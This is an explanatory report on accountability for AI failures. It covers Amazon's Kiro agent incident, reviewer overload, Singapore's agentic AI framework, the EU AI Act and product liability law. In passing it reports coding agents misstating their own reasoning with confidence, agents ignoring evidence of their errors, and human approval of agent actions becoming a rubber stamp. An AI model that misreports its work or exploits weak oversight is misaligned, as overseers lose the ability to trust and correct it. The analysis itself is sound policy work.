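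Amazon later said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept in full because the tool presented information from an old page as current. The engineer could have checked the advice, the wiki's owners could have updated the page, and the tool's developers could have made it show the page's age. Amazon conceded that its systems had let a user's error do more damage than it should have.

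Business Insider's documents describe a different rule from the one Amazon denied. For 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 critical retail systems would have to document the change and have two people review it. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon's denial may be consistent with this rule, because it applies whether or not AI helped make the change.

A general approval rule is also better than one limited to AI-assisted changes. The documents link Amazon's AI assistant Q to the outage on 2 March. According to the same documents, the much larger outage on 5 March followed a change that had skipped the formal approval process. If the 2 March outage was the one incident in which Amazon admits an AI tool was involved, a rule for AI-assisted changes would not have helped prevent the larger one. Such a rule is also easy to evade. An engineer who types a command herself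 on an AI tool's advice may not think of it as AI-assisted, and she has a reason not to mention the tool if doing so means waiting for a senior colleague's approval.

### What each safeguard makes visible

Companies controlled access to live systems long before AI agents existed. These controls can prevent accidents, and they leave evidence of who was responsible for what.

If an agent works through an engineer's account, the records list her as having deleted the environment even if the agent issued the command. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied where necessary to a person or department. The records can then separate the engineer's own actions from those she delegated to the agent.

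Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. This highlights the responsibility of whoever grants the access. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule would not have helped in December, because the engineer already had too much access. A stricter approach is to let the agent investigate but not act. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's own developers use to diagnose faults in live systems. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its actions, and the engineer on duty decides how to respond to the diagnosis.

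Under two-person approval, a second engineer must accept a change before it takes effect, so the author is responsible for the work and the reviewer for her judgement of it. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether its new rule covers access by an agent. These details matter because a colleague who approves a change without reading it is recorded as a reviewer but has not checked the work.

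An action log, which lists what the agent did and when, can show that a failure began long before the step that attracted attention. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents came across evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those none of them acted on it. A log of only the last approval would therefore direct attention to the wrong moment, and often to the wrong person. EU law requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but elsewhere companies largely decide what to keep.

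Backups, gradual rollouts and a delay before permanent deletion make changes reversible. They show how well the system's designers limited the damage one mistake could do, and Amazon admitted a failing in this area in March. Undoing an agent's work can still be difficult. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

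After a failure, many software companies hold a blameless review to find out what made the mistake possible, without punishing the person who made it. This gives people less reason to hide what they did and draws attention to the organisation's responsibility for training, deadlines and tools. Amazon calls its review process Correction of Error and says it examines incidents whether or not customers noticed them. "User error" is an odd public summary of such a review, since the obvious next question is why the role had such broad permissions. Outsiders rarely see the answers, as The Stack counted roughly one full public report a year.

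### What developers check and what they miss

Approval protects a system only if the person approving understands the change. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan before the agent started, and into reviewing its code afterwards. They rarely watched it work. This may be reasonable for code that has not gone live, but a later review cannot stop a command that deletes a live environment, because the command takes effect at once.

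How closely the developers read the code depended on what they were building. One approved "every single line" of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Some also took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer said that agents were wrong about their own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and just as confident when they were wrong.

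Developers using agents also had far more code to review, and they found it slower to understand because they had not written it. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have altered other parts. The seventeen interviews were with skilled enthusiasts at well-resourced companies, so less experienced developers may well do worse, and interviews can't measure how many errors developers miss.

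Surveys and company data suggest that developers check AI-generated code inconsistently. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that some people "stop reviewing the code altogether".

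Amazon's defence in February relied on Kiro asking for authorisation by default. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), published in November, reports how users respond to these requests. During one week of sessions in Kiro's command-line version, the agent asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, which works out to 158 requests and about five refusals per 1,000 actions. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned the requests off from the start.

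Like the recruiter who rarely overruled the hiring software, these users may have had good reason to agree. But people who approve almost everything are badly prepared for the rare request that matters. Amazon's solution is a second AI model that approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers doubtful ones to the user. This should reduce fatigue, but if the model wrongly classifies a deletion as routine, no person will have approved it, and responsibility shifts towards the model's vendor and whoever switched the feature on.

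### A reviewer's minutes per change

Suppose a senior engineer has two hours a day for reviewing her colleagues' changes. Half of the changes need one correction, so she has to read those twice. A careful reading takes ten minutes. Her team then starts using coding agents, and the number of changes rises:

| Changes a day | Readings a day | Time available per reading | Time needed for careful readings |
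|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| 24 | 36 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 6 hours |
| 60 | 90 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 15 hours |

At 24 changes a day, the reviewer has less time to read each one than the loan officer had for each mortgage file. At 60, she can do little more than check that the tests passed. The approval rule is the same and her name is still on every change, but she no longer has a fair chance of noticing a mistake. Her employer knows the volume and sets her hours, so it should bear most of the responsibility for what she misses.

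The reported Amazon rule would have sent junior engineers' work to senior colleagues, which could make this worse. Nolan cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

She could manage if she read only the changes that might do serious damage. If six of the 60 affect critical systems, those six would take nine readings, or 90 minutes. Automated tests and easy reversal would have to guard against errors in the other 54. But it is hard to decide in advance which changes are critical, and a change to a cost-reporting tool in one region might not have qualified.

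### How Singapore divides the duties

Singapore's framework recommends this kind of selective approval. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is guidance for organisations that use agents, whether they build them or buy them. IMDA starts from the principle that these organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It then suggests how to divide the work:

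| Party | Suggested duties |
|---|---|
| Developers and other vendors | Meet the terms agreed with the operator on matters such as security, performance and data protection |
| The operator's leaders | Decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach |
| The operator's product teams | Design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them |
| The operator's security teams | Set minimum protections and test them with simulated attacks |
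| Users | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults |

The vendor's duties are the weakest, because they depend mainly on what the operator can negotiate. IMDA advises operators to look for features such as separate agent identities and logs of the agent's actions. If a product lacks them, the operator should choose another or restrict what the agent can do. A small business is unlikely to get Amazon to rewrite its terms, so restricting the agent may be its only real choice.

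IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. Approval requests should be short and clear, and the organisation should regularly audit whether its reviewers are still effective. An audit of the engineer in the example could start by comparing her reading times with the length of the changes she approved.

Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* summarises the case studies added to the framework in May 2026. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorts requests to its IT support agent by severity and reversibility. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit the resets every two weeks. For moderately risky repairs, it proposes a solution and waits for a person to approve it. It is not allowed to change anyone's permissions. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain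 English before asking for approval, and asks again about suspicious commands even if the user has approved them in advance.

Dayos's system would probably put deleting a live environment in the category of actions forbidden to the agent. The framework would also have made it harder for Amazon to attribute the outage to "user error" alone, because it gives separate duties to the leaders who encouraged the use of Kiro, the teams that controlled permissions and the engineer. But its main tool for holding vendors to account would not have helped, because Amazon had no outside vendor to negotiate with.

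## The EU AI Act: duties for vendors and operators

Singapore's framework is voluntary and leaves many of a vendor's duties to negotiation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 writes a similar division of duties into law. It sets out what vendors and operators must each do before any harm occurs, and it lets regulators fine those who fail to comply. Victims can seek compensation only under other laws. An amendment in 2026 postponed the most important duties, so they will not apply to AI used in hiring, lending or education until December 2027.

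### Providers, deployers and "operators"

A provider, or vendor, develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces, covers both free and paid products. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. In the mortgage case, the Act gives duties to the bank, not to the loan officer personally, because she works under the bank's authority.

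The Act also uses the word "operator", but applies it to every party in the supply chain, including vendors, importers and distributors. In this report, it still means only the organisation that uses the system.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as surgical robots. Others are high-risk because of what they do, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or scoring credit, which are examples from the European Commission's online guide *AI Act*. A vendor may decide that such a system poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only prepares material for a human's assessment. Regulators can overrule that decision, as Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE.

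### What each party owes

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the division of duties largely by who controls what. The vendor decides how the system works, so it must build one that people can supervise. The operator must do the supervising because it decides who uses the system and for what.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the operator what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

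Article 16 lists the vendor's other duties, several of which appear in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Before selling the system, the vendor must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The vendor must also attach the CE mark, register the system, correct faults and keep any logs it controls. For most of the listed uses, including exam marking, the vendor carries out the assessment itself, so no independent body has to confirm before the sale that a human can supervise the system.

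The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of an operator of a high-risk system. The operator must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers before subjecting them to such a system.

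The operator also chooses the human reviewers. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes the Act's requirement that they have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The loan officer's productivity target and four minutes per file might well breach this requirement, but the Act would hold the bank responsible, which gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

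Public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score credit with AI, must also assess how a system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted a template for this assessment and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

### When an operator becomes a vendor

An operator can take on the vendor's duties by what it does to the system. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the operator:

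- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that particular system. Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the vendor did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the vendor assessed.

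Suppose a public university buys a system that marks economics exams, after the high-risk rules have taken effect. It uses the system as sold for a year. Its IT staff then retrain the system on 20,000 of the university's own exam scripts, and finally the university puts its own name on it. The duties change as follows:

| Step | Vendor | University |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Designs the system for oversight and logging, writes the documentation and instructions, assesses conformity and registers the system | Assesses the effect on students' rights before first use |
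| Use as sold | Monitors how the system performs, corrects faults and keeps the logs it controls | Assigns trained examiners who can change marks, follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls and informs students |
| Retraining, if it is a substantial modification | Gives the university documentation, known failure modes and technical access | Takes on the vendor's duties for the retrained system, including a new conformity assessment, and keeps its own |
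| Own name | Has the same duty to help, unless a contract divides the duties differently | Has the vendor's duties even if it never retrained the system, subject to the same contract |

The retraining step is the hardest to classify. If the vendor's original assessment allowed for yearly retraining on similar scripts, and the results stay within the limits it set, the university remains an operator. If the vendor had not planned for retraining, and the retrained system marks students who write in a second language less accurately, the university has probably become the vendor. Schnurr describes a similar case in hiring, where a company regularly retrains a system on the last twelve months of applications and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Even adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings might make the university the vendor. Although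 renaming the system does not change anyone's marks, its legal effect is much clearer.

Schnurr points to EU product guidance that reduces the work of a new conformity assessment, since a company need not repeat tests on anything the modification did not affect. The university would still need staff who could do the rest of the assessment, and few economics departments have them.

Vendors can influence who bears this burden. A vendor that assesses a wide range of future changes at the start lets its customers make those changes and remain operators, while a narrow assessment leaves customers to do the reassessment. A university would be wise to ask which changes the assessment covers before signing the contract.

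The change of purpose matters most for general chatbots. Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a CV-filtering tool on top of a chatbot and so becomes the vendor of a high-risk system. Whether the same applies is less clear if lecturers ask a chatbot to write sample answers and then mark the exams by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary operators into vendors. Companies including Apple and Microsoft support CERRE's series and have an interest in this question, but the concern is reasonable.

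Article 25 also exempts the original vendor from cooperating with such an operator if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The vendor of the exam-marking system cannot rely on this exemption, since its system was high-risk from the start. A chatbot company can put such a clause in its terms of use, and a university that ignored it would then have the vendor's duties without the vendor's documents. The developer of the underlying model has a separate duty to inform companies that build on it, but that information would not cover the whole chatbot.

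Risk can change even when nobody has made a substantial modification. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four connected AI systems from different vendors. One vendor updates the system that scores patients' risk before surgery, making the scores more accurate. But a second system uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward, and its vendor tested it with the old scores. The second system may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though each vendor has kept to its own assessment. This is another example of the problem of many hands, and Article 25 does not clearly make anyone responsible for the combined system. Schnurr also finds the article ill-suited to AI agents, which might take on high-risk work that no operator assigned to them.

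### Fines and the right to an explanation

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, will enforce most of these duties. They can demand documents and logs, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, and of systems whose vendor also developed the general-purpose model inside them.

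Under Article 99, the maximum fine for breaching most vendor or operator duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, while one with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so a public university that neglected its duties might not be fined at all.

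The fines go to the state. A student with a wrong mark can complain to the authority, but she probably wants to find out what happened. If an operator used the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harmed someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the operator explain the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. Unlike Article 22 of the data protection regulation, this right applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so the university could not avoid it by having a lecturer approve the mark.

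### The 2026 postponement

Vendors and operators were originally due to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam marking, hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A vendor that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, which is much easier than proving compliance from scratch. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers vendors' quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

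The European Commission also does not appear to have published guidelines on the division of duties along the value chain by early December 2026. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* shows that it must issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 and on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, said that guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers would follow. Until they do, the university's lawyers have to judge for themselves whether retraining would make the university a vendor. Even once published, the guidelines will not bind the courts.

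The Act's treatment of older systems creates a perverse incentive to leave them unchanged. Orrick explains that a listed system already on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A private college that bought an exam-marking system in November 2027 could keep using it unchanged without these duties, but might take on all the duties of a vendor if it retrained the system to correct a bias. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

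### Can people do the job the Act gives them?

Articles 14 and 26 are based on the assumption that a capable person with the right tools will catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green disputed this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. Green argued that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that they often overrule it in the wrong cases or add biases of their own. Requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifting the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

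Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The AI Act requires some of this preparation, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure how many of the algorithm's errors human reviewers catch.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone seemed to support Green. It combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. People with AI usually did better than people without it, so this is a demanding comparison. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and tested systems far weaker than today's. But adding a person tended to help when the person was more accurate than the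 AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate, and this finding may matter more as AI improves.

A court-review experiment from July 2026 was more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responds and the court can rule for the creditor by default. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. In an audit of 188 requests the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

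The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases to review. Half of the students worked alone. The others saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each of seven legal requirements, with the relevant passages highlighted in the court papers. The assisted students were 6% more accurate and took about a quarter less time. These are the shares of correct answers for four of the requirements:

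| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences could be due to chance. These students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, so some automation bias remained.

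The experiment is better evidence about routine checking than about catching the worst errors. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of those 11, and assisted students rejected nine. Participants also had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, neither of which the court's own staff normally have.

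The task conditions probably explain much of the difference from Green's pessimistic findings. The answer to each question was usually somewhere in about 55 pages of documents, and the assistant showed the students where to look. They could check a highlighted date in seconds, when finding it themselves may have taken minutes. The students were also nearly as accurate as the AI, so they had something to contribute. The radiologists in the mammography experiments may have done so much worse because no single detail on a mammogram settles the question the way a date on a bank statement does.

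On this evidence, the loan officer could do her job well if her screen showed each unpaid debt beside the debtor's full name and date of birth. An examiner could quickly confirm that a student had made an arithmetic mistake, but to check an essay's mark she would have to read the essay and form her own view, which takes about as long as marking it. Article 14 applies to both kinds of marking, but human oversight is likely to work much better for arithmetic.

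A system's overall accuracy does not show how much checking it needs either. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. They found that people had to review 39.2% of one agent's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

### A framework for oversight that works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding whether oversight can work in a particular setting. A reviewer can monitor a system only if she has the relevant information, notices the warning signs in it and interprets them correctly. She can intervene only if she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if there is an action she can take in time. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, which is a stricter test than whether someone has been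 assigned the role.

They also divide oversight into at least three layers. At the university, an examiner would correct individual marks, a technical team would look for patterns across thousands of marks and retrain the system if necessary, and a compliance officer would make sure everyone met their legal and contractual duties.

A numerical example shows why the examiner is not enough. Suppose the system gives second-language students two marks too few out of 100. An examiner's own mark typically differs from the system's by about five marks in either direction, so she would not notice the penalty on any one script. If examiners mark 400 of these students' scripts without seeing the system's marks, the chance error in the average difference is only about a quarter of a mark:

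5 ÷ √400 = 0.25

The two-mark penalty would then be obvious. The technical team could find it, and it would be unfair to blame an examiner for missing it.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. They tried the template only on paper and did not test whether it reduces harm. The framework also does not cover what an operator should do if effective oversight is impossible, though Green's reasoning suggests that the operator should not use the system.

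An operator could test its reviewers directly. For example, the university could include 50 deliberately wrong marks in a practice session and count how many the examiners corrected. If they corrected only ten, the university could hardly claim that human oversight made the system safe.

### The operator explains, but the vendor may hold the records

Suppose a student fails by one mark and asks for an explanation. The university made the decision and has to answer her. It has her script, the mark and a record that an examiner approved it, but the vendor runs the software on its own servers and has updated it twice since the exam.

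According to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Without those records, they may be unable to reconstruct the decision. The vendor might have some of the records, and its suppliers might have others.

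The Act only partly solves this. The vendor and the university must each keep the logs they control, but the Act gives the university no general right to see the vendor's. The Article 25 duty to provide technical documentation and technical access is owed to companies that have become vendors themselves. While the university uses the system as sold, it is entitled to the instructions, and anything more depends largely on its contract. It would therefore have a stronger claim to the technical records if it retrained the system than if it only had to explain the marks.

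Operators may not realise that they have gaps in their evidence. A compliance adviser writing in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many treat keeping evidence as "the vendor's job". The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, since a student who appeals after eight months might find that both parties have lawfully deleted theirs.

The university could deal with most of this before it buys the system. Its contract could require the vendor to store the model version, settings and intermediate scores with every mark, keep them until the deadline for appeals has passed, and hand them over on request. A small college with less bargaining power might not get those terms, but it would still owe its students the same explanation.

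## The EU Product Liability Directive: evidence, compensation and contracts

Fines under the AI Act go to the state, so anyone an AI system injures has to seek compensation under another law. From 9 December 2026, the most important one will be *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. Like the 1985 directive before it, it makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive also makes clear that software and AI count as products, and it makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect.

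The directive covers products first supplied or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough for them to count as new products.

### Who can claim, and for what

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that open the text, list AI systems as products and treat an AI vendor as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

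Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, although an heir, an insurer that has taken over the victim's claim or an organisation representing several victims may sue in the victim's place. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Under the old rules, claimants paid for the first €500 of property damage, but the directive removes this deduction (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

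Under the directive, financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability. Dillon Angulo's claim would be of a kind the directive covers, because the Tesla injured him. Claims by Derek Mobley, Jake Moffatt and the mortgage applicant would not be, because the biased ranking, the wrong answer about air fares and the faulty credit score did not injure anyone or damage any property.

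A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration by users. A vendor would therefore struggle to argue that its system was safe because a human reviewer was supposed to catch every error.

The recitals also state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap where someone is injured. The executive stranded in Matthias's lift would still get no compensation under the directive, because the loss was financial. Part of the gap also remains because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced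 knowledge available while the product was under its control. Software may stay under the vendor's control for years if the vendor can still update it.

### How the evidence rules work

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If she gives the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible and asks for the manufacturer's evidence, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It may have to compile a new document that she can understand. Trade secrets do not automatically excuse it from disclosure, because the court can restrict who sees them. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from her.

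If she still can't prove her case, the court may have to presume part of it. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption, but the directive does not prescribe how, so the last column gives arguments it might use:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer might reply |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective | Other evidence proves it was safe |
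| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The breach had no effect on safety |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective | Someone damaged it after the sale |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | The harm would have happened anyway |
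| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof was not so difficult, or the system worked properly |

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or prove that it is hard to understand. Suppose a court normally has to be about 90% sure, and the claimant's evidence makes a defect 70% likely. She would lose under the usual standard but win with the presumption, unless the manufacturer rebutted it. These percentages are only illustrative, and the directive contains none. The presumption may add little in a country like Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not.

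For opaque systems, these rules matter more than liability without fault. Nobody needs the factory's records to see that a glass bottle that exploded was defective. But a good triage system will sometimes give a wrong score, so a single wrong score doesn't prove a defect. The patient needs to know how the system performed on thousands of similar patients, and often only the vendor can tell her. Without that information, her right to compensation without proof of fault is of little use.

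The rules have weaknesses, though. Tesla told the plaintiffs in Miami that crash data did not exist. If a European court believed a similar denial, it could not hold the company's refusal to disclose against it. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but a victim generally has three years to sue once she knows about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, so the company may have deleted the log before a court can order its disclosure. According to the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective, but the AI Act's logging duty won't apply before December 2027.

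### A triage device from two companies

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital uses an AI triage device. The device maker built it around risk-scoring software from another company. After an update, the software ignores one of the blood tests, and the device puts a man with chest pain in the lowest priority group. The nurse can see that he is grey and sweating, but she follows the device. He waits four hours, and his untreated heart attack causes losses of €300,000.

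The wrong priority and the ignored blood test make the patient's claim plausible, so he can ask for the companies' records of testing the update. If the device maker refuses to disclose them, the court presumes that the device was defective. Heart damage is typical of delayed treatment, so the court then presumes that the defect caused it. The device maker could reply that all the damage had occurred before he arrived.

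Both companies are liable if the software was defective and made the device defective. The device maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the fault appeared after the sale, because it consented to the update. The software company is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the device's design or the device maker's instructions. The device maker then pays alone, which is simpler for the patient than working out which company's engineers made the mistake.

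Their liability is joint and several, so the patient can collect the full €300,000 from either company. He does not bear the risk that one of them cannot pay, as Tesla's victims did under Florida's percentage system. The company that pays can then seek recourse, which means recovering some or all of the money from the other. Suppose he collects from the device maker, and a court considers the software company 70% responsible:

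| Situation | Patient receives | Device maker finally pays | Software company finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recourse | €300,000 | €90,000 | €210,000 |
| The software company is bankrupt and has no assets | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| The software company is small, and the device maker agreed not to seek recourse | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| A contract limits recourse to €50,000, and national law enforces it | €300,000 | €250,000 | €50,000 |

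The nurse's mistake does not reduce what either company owes the patient. She is a third party, and only the patient's own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, can reduce his compensation. He might receive less if he had concealed his symptoms, for example. National law may still let the companies recover a contribution from the hospital, but that claim does not involve the patient. Because of this rule, the patient avoids a long argument over whether the nurse should have overruled the device, though the rule does not settle whether she deserves blame.

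### Why the hospital is usually outside the directive

The hospital used the device but did not make it, so the patient normally has no claim against the hospital under the directive. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it developed its own triage system, or if it substantially modified the device outside the original manufacturer's control and put it back into service. Retraining the software to triage children, when the device maker had only assessed it for adults, might be a substantial modification if it made the device riskier. Even then, the hospital could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes did not affect.

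This leaves a gap where the operator is at fault. The device may work as well as anyone could expect, but the hospital gives each nurse only 40 seconds per patient and ignores complaints about the time limit. Baker McKenzie explains that fault-based claims fall under each country's own law. The patient would usually have to prove that the hospital was careless, without the directive's help on disclosure or its presumptions, while the hospital holds the staffing records and knows what the nurse saw. Even if the patient sues the device maker, only national law can compel the hospital to hand over these records, because the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties.

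### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts compel AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. It would also have covered harms other than physical injury, such as discrimination against job applicants, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that a revised text in July 2024 increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI, which would have made operators harder to exclude from liability.

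On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US vice-president JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Bird & Bird describes a general lack of interest among EU governments. Euronews (2025) reported in July that the Commission had confirmed the withdrawal. In December the European Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge it in court.

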